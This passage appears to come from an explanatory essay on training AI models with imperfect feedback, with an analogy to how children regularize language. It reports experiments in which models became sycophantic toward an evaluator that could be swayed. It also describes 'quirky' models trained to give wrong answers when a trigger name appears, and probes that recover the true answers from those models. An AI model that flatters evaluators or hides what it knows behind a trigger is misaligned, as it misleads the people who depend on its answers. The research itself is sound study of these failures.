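To correct this, Harris and colleagues told the model how easily the evaluator was swayed in each training case. They then tested it with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. Average accuracy rose to 73.8%, but only six of the nine training runs learned to follow the description, and the other three stayed sycophantic. Shuffling the descriptions during training removed the benefit. The method also requires people to know how biased each piece of feedback is, which they won't know for mistakes they haven't noticed.

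In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on responses to political questions, each written with a progressive or conservative slant. The share of the model's responses that were even-handed fell from 82% before this training to 49.8% after it. When the training data labeled each slant and the model was asked for an unbiased response in the test, the share was 64.8%, so the labels recovered less than half of the loss. They treat these figures as a rough guide because the AI model that scored the responses came from the same family as the one that wrote the training data.

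A model trained to imitate mistakes may still contain the right answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then looked for the correct answers using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The best probe recovered 89% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

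These models had learned both rules and a cue for when to use each. Their training data specified which to use, so the experiment can't show which rule a model would use if both fitted the data. It does suggest that researchers may be able to find the truth inside a model that has learned to output something else.

Another approach draws answers out of a pretrained model without any labels, so it needs no teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a test on a task where the model was better than people. Labels from five people were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were correct. The unsupervised method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels.

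The same study includes a task designed to make the method fail, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model already ranked poems by other criteria, and without labels it had no way to discover this one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that factual tasks can fail for a related reason. On datasets with features more salient than truth, none of the standard techniques tested performed reliably, and combining techniques helped only partly. The 80% result is therefore encouraging only for tasks where the correct answer is what the model picks up most easily.

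### When consistency is part of being right

Speakers' own usage determines what is correct in a language. If everyone who learned Tok Pisin as a child puts a marker in the same places, that becomes the correct way to use it, however unpredictably their parents used it. "Wringed" could become standard English if enough people said it. But a sum can be wrong even if everyone agrees on it, and an object can be missing even if everyone believes a tampered camera that shows it is safe.

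Regularizing can help a group of children arrive at a shared language. Suppose two children hear separate samples from speakers who use one form 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If both children match these rates, they will choose the same form 52% of the time. If each child instead hears 11 examples and always uses the more common form, they will agree 63% of the time. With 101 examples each, they will agree about 96% of the time. Either form would work as a convention, so the benefit doesn't depend on which one they choose.

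A child's rule can be consistent and still be wrong if other people use a different one, as with Simon's vehicle handshape. The children who invented their own rules for Sillyspeak were each consistent but would not have agreed with one another. Shared biases can produce agreement where no convention exists yet, as when most of Holtz's participants chose the same gesture order without any examples. If generations of children prefer harmonic word orders, that preference may also be one reason 79% of the languages in the sample are harmonic. The bias would then often lead children to the correct order partly because it had shaped the languages they were learning.

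Because Tok Pisin had no earlier native speakers to match, the children who regularized it reveal less about learning the truth than Simon does.

Checking for consistency can still catch some factual errors. True statements can't contradict one another, so a model that answers yes to both a statement and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. But a model that reversed every correct answer would also pass this test, and so could one that always gave the answers a particular misinformed person would give.

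Some tasks that people give AI models fall between convention and fact. If the goal is to predict which poem a particular person will like, that person's judgment is the target, and a model that substituted its own idea of quality would be wrong. People's ratings of chatbot replies mix matters of taste with matters of fact. A person who prefers short answers can't be mistaken about that preference, but may also prefer a reply because it contains a convincing falsehood. A model that regularizes such ratings has to keep the patterns that reflect taste and discard those that reflect factual mistakes, although both may be equally consistent in the data.
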